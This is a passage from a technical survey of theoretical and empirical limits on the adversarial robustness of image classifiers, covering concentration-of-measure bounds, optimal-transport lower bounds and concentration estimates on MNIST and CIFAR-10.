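If ν has nearly the same densities as P, then moving probability a short distance can turn one into the other. If P is normal with standard deviation σ in every direction and ν is P shifted by a distance s, both sides equal s. Dohmatob calls σ the "natural noise level" of the class.

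The proof is short. Let B be the set of points to which the classifier gives some label other than the correct one for this class, and let e be the probability of B within the class. Let C be the set of points farther than ε from B. These are the inputs on which the classifier is robustly correct. The distribution of a random input that happens to fall in B has relative entropy ln(1/e) from P, so its Wasserstein-2 distance from P is at most σ√(2·ln(1/e)). The same holds for C, with P(C) in place of e. Every point of B is at least ε from every point of C, so moving probability from B to C by way of P gives

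ε ≤ σ√(2·ln(1/e)) + σ√(2·ln(1/P(C))).

Write ε* for the first term on the right. For every ε above ε*, the robust accuracy on the class is at most

exp(−(ε − ε*)²/(2σ²)).

At a 1% error rate, ε* is 3.03σ. The bound falls to 50% at 4.21σ and to 1% at 6.07σ, twice the critical radius. For a normal class, the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality gives the exact radii for these two levels, 2.33σ and 4.65σ, so the general method is again looser. If the class has 3,072 independent features, each with standard deviation σ, two typical inputs are about 78σ apart, so 6σ is a small perturbation. But σ is at least the standard deviation along the direction in which the class varies most. If the inputs vary mainly in a few directions, 6σ may be larger than the typical distance between them.

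Dohmatob also bounds the average distance to an error by σ(√(2·ln(1/e)) + √(π/2)). The printed theorem omits the 2 under the first root, although the proof has it. Without the 2, the bound is false for a normal class whose errors form a half-space of probability 10⁻¹⁰. The average distance is 6.36σ, but the printed formula gives an upper bound of only 6.05σ.

### Which earlier results it recovers

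Many distributions satisfy the inequality. A normal distribution does, with σ equal to its largest standard deviation in any direction. So does any distribution whose log-density curves downward at least as strongly as a normal distribution's. A uniform distribution on a sphere of radius r in n dimensions satisfies it with σ close to r/√n. If P satisfies it with σ, then applying a function with Lipschitz constant L to samples from P gives a distribution that satisfies it with Lσ. This rule covers the smooth generators of Fawzi and colleagues and the cube of Shafahi and colleagues.

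Dohmatob describes the earlier theorems as "very special cases" of this one. That is correct for the concentric spheres, apart from the constants. In 500 dimensions and at a 1% error rate, the general bound on the average distance to an error is 0.19, compared with 0.10 from Gilmer and colleagues. For generators and cubes, the general theorem recovers how sets expand but not the conclusion about perfect classifiers, because the critical radius is infinite at e = 0.

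### Small changes to every feature

Dohmatob extended the theorem to the ℓ∞ metric, in which an attacker may change every feature by up to ε. The critical radius there is smaller by a factor of √p, where p is the number of features. With 10,000 features and a 1% error rate, that radius would be 0.03σ, and robust accuracy would fall to 1% or less at ε = 0.06σ.

This extension is false in general. Changing each of p features by at most ε gives a change of Euclidean length at most ε√p. The proof relies on the converse, that an attacker can make any change of length ε√p by changing each feature by at most ε. The converse is false because a change of that length can be entirely in one feature. For example, suppose a class is normal with standard deviation σ, and the classifier errs exactly when the first feature is more than 2.33σ above its mean. Changing the other features doesn't help the attacker,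 so at ε = 0.06σ robust accuracy is about 98.8%, far from 1%.

*Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* (2021) gives a correct bound for normal distributions. If the features are independent and each has standard deviation σ, expanding a set of probability a by ε in the ℓ∞ metric gives a set of probability at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(a) + ε/σ). This bound does not depend on the number of features, and the half-space in the example attains it.

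Both of Dohmatob's experiments used ℓ∞ attacks. In the first, two normal classes differed slightly in every feature, and a small network learned to tell them apart. (The text gives 1,000 features and the figure caption 10,000.) As ε increased, robust accuracy fell slowly up to the predicted critical radius and then very quickly. By the time ε reached twice that radius, robust accuracy was below the ordinary error rate. The prediction can hold here despite the faulty proof because a good classifier for these data adds up evidence from all the features. Its boundary runs diagonally to the axes, so an ℓ∞ attacker does gain a factor of √p.

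In the second experiment, a convolutional network classified handwritten digits from MNIST with 98% accuracy, and its robust accuracy again declined slowly and then rapidly. Dohmatob suggested that real data might also be concentrated, but called for more extensive experiments. The curve is weak evidence for concentration, because robust accuracy also falls abruptly if most images happen to lie at similar distances from the network's decision boundary.

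### Many weak features

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, May 2018) gives an example of an ℓ∞ attacker's advantage over many features. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One strong feature, x₁, equals y with probability p and −y otherwise. The other d features are weak, each normal with mean ηy and standard deviation 1, where η is small.

Take p = 0.95, d = 10,000 and η = 3/√d = 0.03. A single weak feature has the same sign as the label only 51.2% of the time. But the average of all 10,000 has mean 0.03y and standard deviation 0.01, so its sign is correct 99.87% of the time. Suppose an attacker shifts every weak feature by 0.06 against the label, which is only 6% of each feature's standard deviation. The mean of the average moves to −0.03y, and the average then has the wrong sign 99.87% of the time.

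This attack defeats every very accurate classifier, including those that don't use the average. It shifts the weak features by 2η, which gives them exactly the distribution they would have under the opposite label (the apparent label). A classifier's only inputs are x₁ and the weak features, so it cannot detect whether an attack has taken place.

Let u be the probability that a classifier rejects the label that the weak features suggest when x₁ supports that label, and v the probability that it does so when x₁ contradicts it. Without an attack, the suggested label is correct, and x₁ supports it with probability p. The ordinary error is therefore

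δ = p·u + (1 − p)·v.

Under attack, the suggested label is wrong, so the classifier is right exactly when it rejects it. x₁ now contradicts the suggested label with probability p, which gives an accuracy under attack of

(1 − p)·u + p·v.

Multiplying δ by p/(1 − p) gives p²u/(1 − p) + p·v. Since p is at least ½, p²/(1 − p) is at least 1 − p, so this is at least as large as the accuracy under attack. Hence

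robust accuracy ≤ p·δ/(1 − p) whenever ε is at least 2η.

With p = 0.95, a classifier with 99% ordinary accuracy has a robust accuracy of at most 19%, and one with 96% has at most 76%. Robust accuracy also cannot exceed ordinary accuracy, 1 − δ. The two limits meet at δ = 5%, so no classifier has a robust accuracy above 95%. A classifier that looks only at x₁ reaches 95% for every ε below 1, because a change smaller than 1 cannot reverse the sign of x₁.

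The labels in this example are not quite deterministic, because the normal distributions overlap and so any input can occur with either label. Relabelling each input by the sign of its average weak feature makes the labels deterministic and changes only 0.13% of them. This changes any classifier's robust error by at most 0.13 percentage points, so the minimum stays at about 5%. The sign of the average now classifies every input correctly, but its robust error at ε = 0.06 is about 99.9%. The most accurate classifier here is therefore very different from the most robust one, whereas on the concentric spheres the same rule is both.

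Tsipras and colleagues proposed that something similar happens with images. On CIFAR-10, training a network against attacks of 8/255 per colour value raised its robust accuracy from 0% to 42% but lowered its ordinary accuracy from 92% to 80%. Adversarial training sometimes improved ordinary accuracy when training data were scarce, especially on MNIST, but the benefit disappeared with more data. The loss of ordinary accuracy could come from a conflict built into the data or from a training method that finds worse classifiers than the data allow, and the measurements cannot distinguish between the two.

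Dohmatob opens with this example, using p = 0.7, and presents the general theorem as an extension of it. However, the theorem doesn't cover the strong feature, because a feature with only two possible values fails the transportation-cost inequality for every σ. Moving a small probability q from −1 to +1 gives a Wasserstein-2 distance of 2√q, while the right-hand side of the inequality shrinks in proportion to q. With p = 0.95 and 10,000 weak features, the ℓ∞ formula with σ = 1 would limit the robust accuracy of the classifier that uses only x₁ to 5% at ε = 0.05, but its actual robust accuracy is 95%.

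### The assumptions compared

| Theorem | Assumption about the data | Needs initial errors? | Limits perfect classifiers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gilmer and colleagues | Each class is uniform on a sphere | Yes | No |
| Fawzi and colleagues | A smooth generator turns normal variables into inputs | No | Yes |
| Tsipras and colleagues | Many weak features and one imperfect strong feature | No | Yes |
| Diochnos and colleagues | All bit strings are equally likely | Yes | No |
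| Mahloujifar and colleagues, main theorem | The whole distribution is concentrated | Yes | No |
| Shafahi and colleagues | Class densities on a sphere or cube have a low ceiling | No | Yes |
| Dohmatob | Each class satisfies the transportation-cost inequality | Yes, in that class | No |

The theorems that limit perfect classifiers all assume something that brings the classes close together. A smooth generator cannot jump from one class to another, and a class whose density has a low upper bound fills so much of the space that its expansion reaches most of the rest. In the example with weak features, shifting each one by 0.06 turns one class's weak features into the other's. Assumptions about each class separately cannot bring the classes close together, because they stay true when the classes are moved farther apart.

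In the slides *Limits on Robustness to Adversarial Examples* (2019), Dohmatob acknowledged that "the theory fails for perfect classifiers". Dohmatob called for bounds that hold for every classifier and depend only on the geometry of the two class distributions, and pointed to work on optimal transport that had just begun to provide them.

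## 2019: the exact condition, the distance between classes

In 2019, researchers found the kind of bound Dohmatob had asked for, at least for two classes. Zero robust error is attainable if the classes lie more than 2ε apart, but not if they are closer than that. In the latter case, the size of the unavoidable error depends on how many inputs of one class have a partner in the other within 2ε. These results require no assumptions about dimension, smoothness or concentration.

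### Why the threshold is 2ε

Let D be the distance between the supports of the two classes (the infimum of the distances between an input of one class and an input of the other). Suppose D is greater than 2ε, and a classifier gives every point the label of the nearer support. If an attacker moves an input of class 0 by at most ε, it stays within ε of the support of class 0. By the triangle inequality, it is at least D − ε from the support of class 1, which is more than ε, so the classifier still labels it correctly. The same holds for class 1, so the classifier has zero robust error. With more than two classes, the rule works if every pair of supports is more than 2ε apart.

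Now suppose D is less than 2ε. Then some point x₀ in the support of class 0 and some point x₁ in the support of class 1 are a distance s < 2ε apart. Their midpoint m is s/2 from each. Let r = ε − s/2, which is positive. Every input within r of x₀ or x₁ is within ε of m.

Because x₀ is in the support of class 0, inputs of that class fall within r of x₀ with positive probability, and likewise for x₁ and class 1. The midpoint m is therefore in the perturbation balls of two groups of inputs with different correct labels. Whichever label a classifier gives to m, it fails on one of the groups. Every classifier therefore has a robust error of at least the smaller of the two groups' probabilities.

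The second half of the proof needs only a midpoint, so it works in any number of dimensions. High dimension matters only because it affects the distances between classes. Two bit strings do not always have an exact midpoint, but if they differ in at most 2ε bits, where ε is a whole number, some string is within ε bit flips of both.

If D is exactly 2ε, whether zero robust error is attainable depends on the data. Suppose one class is uniform on the interval from 0 to 0.4 and the other on the interval from 0.6 to 1, with ε = 0.1. The only inputs from different classes that an attacker can move to the same point are 0.4 and 0.6, and each has probability zero, so zero robust error is attainable. On the concentric spheres at ε = 0.15, the attacker can move every inner input to a point that some outer input can also reach, and the lowest robust error is 1/2. If the attacker must move an input by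 strictly less than ε, zero is always attainable at D = 2ε. *Constructing a provably adversarially-robust classifier from a high accuracy one* uses this stricter rule, so it gives zero robust error for the spheres at 0.15.

### How much error is unavoidable

The criterion is sensitive to very rare inputs. If one dog photograph in a billion were within 2ε of a cat photograph, zero robust error could be impossible even though the unavoidable error would be only about one in a billion.

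A lemma in *Constructing a provably adversarially-robust classifier* shows that the lowest attainable robust error equals the smallest total probability of inputs we must delete to leave the classes at least 2ε apart. If we delete the inputs that count toward a classifier's robust error, any two remaining inputs with different labels must be at least 2ε apart, because otherwise the classifier would have to give their midpoint both labels. Conversely, once we have deleted enough inputs to separate the classes by 2ε, a classifier that gives every point the label of the nearer remaining class can fail only on the deleted inputs.

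Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, obtained the same quantity by pairing inputs. A coupling pairs each input of class 0 with an input of class 1, possibly at random, in such a way that both classes keep their own distributions. Let a pair cost 0 if its two inputs are at most 2ε apart and 1 otherwise, and let C be the lowest average cost of any coupling. If the classes are equally likely, then

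lowest attainable robust error = (1 − C)/2.

Here 1 − C is the largest share of each class that a coupling can match with the other class at a distance of at most 2ε. The perturbation balls of two inputs this close share a point, so every classifier fails on at least one of the two inputs. The failure rates on the two classes therefore add up to at least 1 − C. The robust error is the average of these rates, so it is at least (1 − C)/2.

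It is harder to show that some classifier does this well. For a finite set of images, Bhagoji and colleagues note that this is essentially the König–Egerváry theorem from graph theory. Suppose we draw a line between every two images that have different labels and are at most 2ε apart. By the theorem, the largest number of lines with no image in common equals the smallest number of images whose deletion removes every line. If each class has 1,000 images and that largest number is 100, deleting 100 of the 2,000 images is enough to separate the classes, so the lowest robust error is 5%.

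For general distributions, Pydi and Jog (2019), in *Adversarial risk via optimal transport and optimal couplings*, gave a shorter proof based on a theorem of Volker Strassen. It implies that

1 − C = 1 − sup (P₁(A) − P₀(A expanded by 2ε)),

where P₀ and P₁ are the distributions of the two classes and the supremum is over all closed sets A. Each set A suggests a classifier, which outputs 1 on the ε-expansion of A and 0 elsewhere. It is robustly correct on every class-1 input in A, and it fails on class 0 only for inputs within 2ε of A. The best choice of A brings the robust error down to the limit set by the best coupling.

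At ε = 0, two inputs form a close pair only if they are identical. Deterministic labels rule out such pairs, so the formula gives zero. Unlike the main theorem of Mahloujifar and colleagues or Dohmatob's, the formula applies to classifiers with no ordinary errors and at every radius. The version by Bhagoji and colleagues doesn't need a distance. It treats two inputs as a close pair whenever an attacker could turn both into the same input, so it also covers attacks such as small rotations.

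An example in *Constructing a provably adversarially-robust classifier* uses the two methods together. The classes are two circles of radius 1 in a plane, each passing through the other's centre, and the inputs are spread evenly over both. The circles cross at two points, so D = 0 and zero robust error is impossible at any positive radius. Near each crossing, the circles resemble two straight lines at an angle of 60°. Two inputs at the same distance s from the crossing, one on each line, are s apart, so every input within 2ε of a crossing can be paired with one in the other class at most 2ε away. This gives a lower limit of about 0.64ε on the robust error. Deleting the parts of one circle that are within 2ε of the other separates the classes and removes a fraction of about 0.74ε of the inputs, which is an upper limit on the lowest robust error. At ε = 0.01, the lowest robust error is between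 about 0.64% and 0.74%, even if the plane is part of a space with a million dimensions.

The pairing formula works only for two classes, and Pydi and Jog left open whether a similar formula exists for more. For example, if three equally likely inputs have different labels and are all within 2ε of each other, a classifier can be robustly correct on only one of them, so the lowest robust error is 2/3. But only one pair can be formed without reusing an input, which guarantees an error of only 1/3. Deleting inputs still gives the right answer, though finding the smallest set to delete can be computationally hard.

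### The interval example

Pairing proves the claim about inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1, with correct label 1 above one half and ε at most 1/4. Each input x between 1/2 − 2ε and 1/2 is paired with x + 2ε. The two have different labels, but a change of size ε can turn either into x + ε. Whatever label a classifier gives x + ε is wrong for one of them, so every classifier fails on at least one input of each pair. The lower inputs of the pairs have total probability 2ε, so the robust error is at least 2ε. The true labelling has a robust error of exactly 2ε, so this is the minimum.

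The lower limit on robust error depends on how the inputs are paired. Matching x with x + 1/2 uses every input, but each pair is 1/2 apart, so it gives no lower limit for ε below 1/4. This matching keeps the inputs in order, which minimizes the average distance within pairs, as optimal transport usually aims to do. Here, though, a pair slightly more than 2ε apart counts the same as one much farther apart. It can be better to leave some inputs without a close match so that others can be paired within 2ε.

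Limits based on average distance are correspondingly weak. If W is the smallest average distance at which a coupling can pair the classes, Pydi and Jog show that the lowest robust error is at least

½(1 − W/2ε).

On the interval, W = 1/2. At ε = 0.3, this formula gives a lower limit of 8%, but the lowest robust error is 50%, because every input has a partner within 0.6.

The same method gives a short proof of Frank's 10% minimum at ε = 1/8, for data in which the −1 inputs lie within 1/4 of zero and the +1 inputs lie farther out. Shifting every −1 input outwards by 1/4 places it among the +1 inputs, which are three times as dense there, so each −1 input can have its own +1 partner. Every classifier's robust error is therefore at least the total probability of the −1 inputs, which is 10%.

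Factors of two are easy to lose in these calculations. As printed, Pydi and Jog's theorem about two uniform distributions on intervals gives 4ε for the interval example. The theorem omits a factor of ½ that is in their general formula, and restoring it gives 2ε. In another of their examples, one class is always 0, the other is uniform between 0 and 1, and ε = 3/4. They give a lowest robust error of 3/8, but the correct value is 1/2 because all the inputs are within 1 of each other, which is less than 2ε.

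### Normal classes

The best coupling is hard to find for most distributions, but Bhagoji and colleagues found it for two equally likely normal classes with means μ and −μ and the same covariance. The attacker chooses one shift z of permitted size, subtracts it from every input of the first class and adds it to every input of the second. The means are then μ − z and −(μ − z), so the classes overlap more. If α is the smallest length of μ − z the attacker can achieve, measured in standard deviations, every classifier has a robust error of at least 1 − Φ(α). A suitable linear classifier achieves this bound, so both the attack and the classifier are optimal.

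Take the Euclidean metric, and suppose that the features are independent with standard deviation σ and that the means are a distance s apart. The lowest robust error is then

1 − Φ((s/2 − ε)/σ)

for ε up to s/2, and 1/2 beyond that. With s = 6σ, it is 0.13% with no attacker, 2.3% at ε = σ and 16% at ε = 2σ. Up to ε = 3σ, the best classifier chooses the nearer mean. Beyond that, a constant classifier is better. At ε = 4σ, the nearer-mean rule has a robust error of 84%. Pydi and Jog point to this sudden change as evidence that the best classifier can be very sensitive to the radius.

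Normal distributions extend over the whole space, so D = 0 and zero robust error is impossible at every radius. The unavoidable error can be tiny, though, for example 0.003% at s = 10σ and ε = σ. The labels are also not quite deterministic, but making them so by relabelling, as in the example with weak features, changes only 0.13% of them at s = 6σ.

An attacker who can change every feature by up to ε does best by moving each feature's mean towards zero by ε, or all the way to zero if it is closer than that. A feature whose mean is within ε of zero then no longer helps distinguish the classes. Suppose every feature has standard deviation 1, one strong feature has mean 2, and 10,000 weak features have mean 0.03. At ε = 0.03, the formulas give the following errors.

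| Classifier | Ordinary error | Robust error at ε = 0.03 |
|---|---|---|
| Weights every feature by its mean (best with no attacker) | 0.016% | 13.7% |
| Uses only the strong feature (best at ε = 0.03) | 2.3% | 2.4% |

Bhagoji and colleagues attribute this conflict between accuracy and robustness to a mismatch between the attacker's metric and the shape of the data. If the set of permitted shifts has the same shape as the covariance, as it does in the Euclidean example, one linear classifier is both the most accurate and the most robust, until the shifts are large enough that the constant classifier is more robust.

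### Results for images

Bhagoji and colleagues also calculated the lowest attainable robust error on real images from MNIST (digits), CIFAR-10 (photographs) and Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing). From each dataset they took 2,000 training images of class 3 and 2,000 of class 7, which in MNIST are the digits 3 and 7. They measured all 4 million distances between images of different classes, kept the pairs no more than 2ε apart, and computed the largest possible set of these pairs in which no image appears twice.

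For comparison, they trained networks on attacked images and then attacked the trained networks. They used a three-layer convolutional network for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST and a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10.

| | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary accuracy of the network | 99.9% | 99.9% | 97% |
| Euclidean radius beyond which robust training failed | 3.8 | 4.8 | 1.5 |
| Largest-change radius at which some error became unavoidable on the sample | 0.5 | 0.5 | just above 0.2 |
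| Largest-change radius up to which robust training worked | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

Under the Euclidean metric, the networks' robust error was above the calculated minimum, and the gap widened as the radius grew. The gap was largest for CIFAR-10. The attack may have missed some adversarial examples, in which case the true gap is larger.

In the last two rows, the attacker may change every pixel value by up to ε, on a scale from 0 to 1. The last CIFAR-10 figure is the largest radius at which Bhagoji and colleagues knew of a successful defence. At a radius of 0.5, an attacker can turn any image uniformly grey, so the minimum robust error is 1/2 for any two equally likely classes. On the MNIST and Fashion-MNIST samples, the calculated minimum was almost always zero below that radius. On CIFAR-10, it became positive only at radii far above the commonly used 8/255, or about 0.03. Pydi and Jog, who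 used larger samples and compared class 3 with class 5, also found a minimum of zero on CIFAR-10 at radii as high as 40/255.

An adversary needed a much larger Euclidean radius to force a classifier down to chance on CIFAR-10 than on the other two datasets, and Bhagoji and colleagues concluded that CIFAR-10's classes are better separated. Part of the difference may come from image size. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values and an MNIST image has 784, so the same typical difference per value gives a distance about twice as long. But robust training failed at a much smaller radius on CIFAR-10, so the calculated minimum does not predict which dataset is hardest for a network.

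### What a finite sample can show

The calculated minimum is exact for the sampled images, so no classifier can do better on them, even one that has memorized them all. It tends to underestimate the minimum for the distribution the images came from. The best classifier for the distribution has, on average, the same robust error on a random sample as on the distribution, and the best classifier for the sample does at least as well on that sample. The sample minimum is therefore, on average, no higher than the true one.

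If even one pair of correctly labelled images from different classes is less than 2ε apart, then the supports of those classes are also less than 2ε apart, and no classifier has zero robust error on the distribution. Finding no such pair is much weaker evidence that zero robust error is possible, especially in high dimension.

For the cube split at x₁ = 1/2, the lowest robust error on a sample can be far below the true minimum. In 3,072 dimensions, the true minimum at ε = 1/4 is 1/2, because every point has a partner in the other class exactly 1/2 away along the first axis. But random points in this cube are typically about 22.6 apart. With 2,000 samples from each class, even the closest of the 4 million pairs between classes would almost certainly be more than 20 apart. The sample minimum would then still be zero at ε = 10, forty times the radius at which the true minimum reaches 1/2.

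Pydi and Jog similarly wrote that where they calculated a minimum of zero, the minimum for the true distributions may be positive at large radii. They tried to get a more informative limit by adding normally distributed noise around each image, as some training methods do. They paired the images, then applied the formula for normal classes to each pair. On CIFAR-10, with a Euclidean radius of 3 and the largest noise level they highlight, every classifier has a robust error of at least 25% on the noisy images.

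That noise level is so extreme that the result reveals little about ordinary photographs. The noise's standard deviation in every colour value is half the mean distance between images of the two classes. Two images at that mean distance are two standard deviations apart, so a classifier choosing between their noisy versions would be wrong 16% of the time even without an attacker. The formula reaches 25% at a standard deviation of about 9, although colour values run only from 0 to 1.

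The gap between the networks and the sample minimum means that some classifier is more robust than the networks on those particular images. That classifier can be a rule that finds the nearest stored image, and this rule might do badly on new images. Deciding whether better classifiers exist for image data in general requires more evidence about the distances between classes, which researchers began to collect in 2020.

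### Parity functions and the choice of definition

Parity functions are the extreme case of classes that lie close together. Flipping one chosen bit always reverses the correct label, so the true labelling has a robust error of 1. If all n-bit strings are equally likely, pairing each string with the one that differs only in that bit matches every string in one class with a string in the other. Every classifier therefore has a robust error of at least 1/2, and a constant classifier achieves exactly 1/2.

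Gourdeau and colleagues see this as a reason to prefer the error-region definition, which they call exact-in-the-ball. A learner that can request the labels of n strings of its choice can identify a parity function exactly, yet under the corrupted-instance definition that function still has the maximum robust error. They want an attack to count as successful only if it finds a point where the classifier differs from the correct function.

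The true labelling can have high robust error even when another classifier has zero robust error. Suppose only the strings 000 and 111 occur, with equal probability, and the correct label is the parity of the three bits, so 000 has label 0 and 111 has label 1. When ε = 1, the strings differ in more than 2ε bits, and a classifier that outputs the majority bit has zero robust error. The parity function has robust error 1, because flipping any one bit changes its answer.

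Under the exact-in-the-ball definition, the ranking of the two classifiers reverses. When an attacker turns 000 into 100, the parity function gives 1, which is now the correct label, and the majority rule gives 0, which is wrong. The majority rule is the better classifier if 100 is a damaged copy of 000, while the parity function is better if 100 is a new string with its own correct answer.

Under the exact-in-the-ball definition, a perfect classifier always exists, but the data may not be enough to identify it. Gourdeau and colleagues give an example in which the first two bits of every input agree and the correct label is either the first bit or the second. Both labeling rules fit all the data equally well, but flipping one of those two bits makes the rules disagree. Every classifier therefore has an exact-in-the-ball robust error of at least 1/2 under one of the rules.

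### Zero robust error as an assumption

Later work in learning theory often assumes that zero robust error is attainable. *Towards Consistency in Adversarial Classification* (Meunier, Ettedgui and colleagues, 2022) calls a distribution ε-realisable if its lowest attainable robust error at radius ε is zero. Separated classes satisfy this condition, but classes closer than 2ε do not. At ε = 0, the condition requires only that some classifier makes no ordinary errors, which is always true when labels are deterministic. The condition may fail at a larger ε, so the assumption needs a stated radius.

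Meunier and colleagues use this condition to study the losses that networks minimize in training. The number of errors is hard to minimize directly, so training usually minimizes a convex substitute, such as the logistic loss, which depends on a numerical score whose sign is the predicted label. Without an attacker, minimizing the logistic loss also minimizes the ordinary error. They show that with an attacker, there is no convex loss of this kind whose minimization also minimizes the robust error for every distribution. But if the distribution is ε-realisable, any such loss that works for ordinary classification also works for robust classification.

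The assumption matters, for example, when two equally likely inputs have different labels and their perturbation balls share a point. Raising the score at that point helps one input and hurts the other equally, so a score of zero everywhere minimizes the convex loss. Scores very close to zero give almost the same loss, but their signs can vary within each ball so that the attacker succeeds on both inputs. The robust error is then 1, while a constant classifier's would be 1/2. If the inputs are more than 2ε apart, their balls don't overlap, and training can lower the loss further only by making the score strongly positive throughout one ball and strongly negative throughout the other.

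## 2019 to 2022: measuring concentration in image data

The concentration theorems of 2018 can explain the failures of image classifiers only if image data behave like a high-dimensional sphere, where every set holding 1% of the points lies close to nearly all the other points. Nobody knows the distribution of natural images, but a single error set that lies far from most images is enough to show that a dataset is not concentrated in this way.

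### A half-space of handwritten digits

In an appendix to their work on spheres, Gilmer and colleagues looked for such a set in MNIST among half-spaces. A sphere is the same in every direction, so all half-spaces that cut off 1% of it are equally far from a typical point. MNIST images have 784 pixel values, but about 100 directions account for most of the variation. They chose the direction in which the training images vary most and placed the boundary so that 1% of those images lay beyond it. On separate test images, the half-space again held 1%, and the average distance to it was 6.59.

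So no theorem can guarantee an average distance below 6.59 to every error set that holds 1% of MNIST. An ordinary convolutional network with an error rate of 0.7% had errors at an average distance of only 1.3, about a fifth of that. On the concentric spheres, by contrast, the average distance for trained networks was close to the largest possible for an error set of the same size.

A network trained on attacked images had twice the error rate, 1.4%, but its errors were about 5.0 away on average, although Gilmer and colleagues expected the true distance to be somewhat smaller. The network was more robust despite its higher ordinary error.

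Errors in other half-spaces of MNIST would be far more harmful. One half-space that cut across a direction with little variation held only 0.01% of the images, but its average distance from MNIST images was 0.084, so a classifier with errors there would be extremely fragile. If MNIST were concentrated, every error set of a given size would be close to most images, and the half-space at 6.59 is a counterexample.

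### Searching for the error set that grows least

Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, developed a general method. They used a version of the concentration function that covers sets of any size, not only those holding half of the probability. For an error rate a and a radius ε, let

h(a, ε) = the smallest probability of the ε-expansion of any set with probability at least a.

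Every classifier with ordinary error of at least a has error-region robust error of at least h(a, ε). No higher bound can hold for all such classifiers, because for any set E, some classifier is wrong everywhere in E and correct everywhere else. If small perturbations do not change the correct label, the same bound applies to the usual robust error.

Calculating h would require knowing the distribution and searching every possible set. A sample can't replace the distribution if the search is unrestricted. Someone could choose 1% of the training images, with a tiny ball around each, as the error set. Images lie so far apart that a small expansion of this set would reach no other training image, so the data would seem not to be concentrated. The same would happen with a sample from a high-dimensional sphere, even though the sphere is concentrated.

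The researchers therefore searched only simple families of sets, for which the share of the sample in each set and in its expansion must be close to the true probability. If all these shares are within δ of the true probabilities, then the smallest expansion found in the sample lies between h(a − δ, ε) − δ and h(a + δ, ε) + δ, where h now covers only sets in the family. When they tried sets defined by neural networks, for which no such guarantee is known, the results on training images did not carry over to new images.

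For attacks that change every pixel value by up to ε, each set in the family is the region outside a union of T boxes. For Euclidean attacks, each set is a union of T balls. Mahloujifar and colleagues proved that the estimate converges to the true h as T grows, if the sample has at least T⁴ images and the search finds the best set in the family. The theorem does not bound the estimate's error for any particular T. For CIFAR-10 they used T = 40, which would require 2.56 million images, but the dataset has 60,000.

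Finding the best boxes exactly is too hard, so the search uses a shortcut:

1. Rank the training images by the distance to their 50th nearest neighbour, and keep those in the densest regions.
2. Group these images into T clusters and draw a box around each.
3. Treat everything outside the boxes as the error set, and adjust how many images to keep until this set holds a fraction a of the data.

Expanding the error set by ε moves every side of every box inwards by ε. If most images lie deep inside the boxes, the expanded set contains few images. The researchers measured the final set and its expansion on test images, and compared the results with those of published networks that had similar ordinary error.

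| Data and attack | Network: ordinary error | Network: robust error | Error set found | Its expansion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, each value changed by up to 0.3 | 1.2% | 10.7% | 1.35% | 8.3% |
| MNIST, Euclidean radius 1.5 | 1.0% | 20.0% | 1.08% | 2.1% |
| CIFAR-10, each value changed by up to 8/255 | 12.7% | 53.0% | 14.2% | 29.2% |

Apart from sampling error, any set the search finds expands at least as much as the set with the smallest possible expansion. The last column is therefore an upper limit on the robust error that concentration can force on a classifier. On CIFAR-10, concentration can account for at most 29 of the network's 53 percentage points of robust error.

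Mahloujifar and colleagues also describe these figures as estimated lower bounds on the robust error of existing classifiers, and conclude from the top row that the MNIST network was close to the best possible. That follows only if the search found the set that expands least. Otherwise, the MNIST network may be far from the limit too.

### Half-spaces instead of boxes

Prescott, Zhang and Evans found much better sets in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*. They adapted the half-spaces that Gilmer and colleagues had used to other metrics. A half-space contains the inputs for which some weighted sum of pixel values is below a threshold. If an attacker can change each value by up to ε, the sum can change by at most ε times the total size of the weights. The expansion of a half-space is therefore another half-space, whose images are easy to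 count exactly. Half-spaces are also a simple enough family that a few thousand images are enough in practice.

A good half-space has a weighted sum that varies widely between images but that an attacker can barely change. The search starts from the principal components, the directions in which the data vary most. It raises the weights in each direction to various powers, which can shift emphasis towards the few largest weights, and keeps the half-space with the smallest expansion.

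The researchers tested the method on 784 independent standard normal variables, for which the answer is known. At ε = 1, a set holding 5% of the probability must grow to hold at least 25.95%. The half-space search found a set that grew to 26.4%, while the best set from the box search grew to 89.8%. This test favours half-spaces, which are optimal for normal data, but the improvement on images was also large.

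| Data | Largest change per value | Starting error | Expansion, boxes | Expansion, half-space |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | about 1.2% | 7.2% | 1.75% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.3 | 5–6% | 17.5% | 8.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 5–6% | 8.1% | 5.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 5–6% | 18.1% | 6.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 16/255 | about 5% | 28.8% | 7.3% |

With the MNIST result, the trained network's robust error no longer appears to match the limit. At the same radius and nearly the same ordinary error, the network had a robust error of 10.7%, while a half-space grows to only 1.75%.

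Prescott and colleagues divide the possible error in such estimates into three parts. The estimate of h is too high if the family leaves out the best set, or if the search misses the best set in the family. Sampling error can make the estimate too high or too low, but repeating the procedure on different random splits of the images changed the CIFAR-10 figure at 8/255 by only about 0.1 percentage points. A better set could not lower the estimate much, because an expansion cannot be smaller than the set itself. On CIFAR-10 at this radius, the half-space held 5.2% of the test images before expansion and 6.3% after it, so concentration can add only about one percentage point to an error of this size.

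A calculation with a single pixel shows why the growth is so small. One colour value in CIFAR-10 has a standard deviation of about 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, so a change of 8/255 is only about an eighth of a standard deviation. Suppose a classifier fails on exactly the 5% of images in which that value is lowest. If the value were normally distributed, an attacker could raise the failure rate only to 6.4% with a change of that size.

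These measurements concern classifiers that already make errors. For a perfect classifier and two equally likely classes, concentration gives a lower bound of ½ − α(ε) on robust error. In the single-pixel calculation, a set with 50% of the probability grows to about 55%, so that bound would be at most about 5%. Robust error could still be forced higher if the classes lie close together.

### Estimates from image generators

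In 2020, Zhang and colleagues used their separate generators for each class to study generated images in place of real ones. If the generator for a class has Lipschitz constant L, and a classifier's ordinary error on that class is a, the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality gives an error-region robust error on the class of at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(a) + ε/L).

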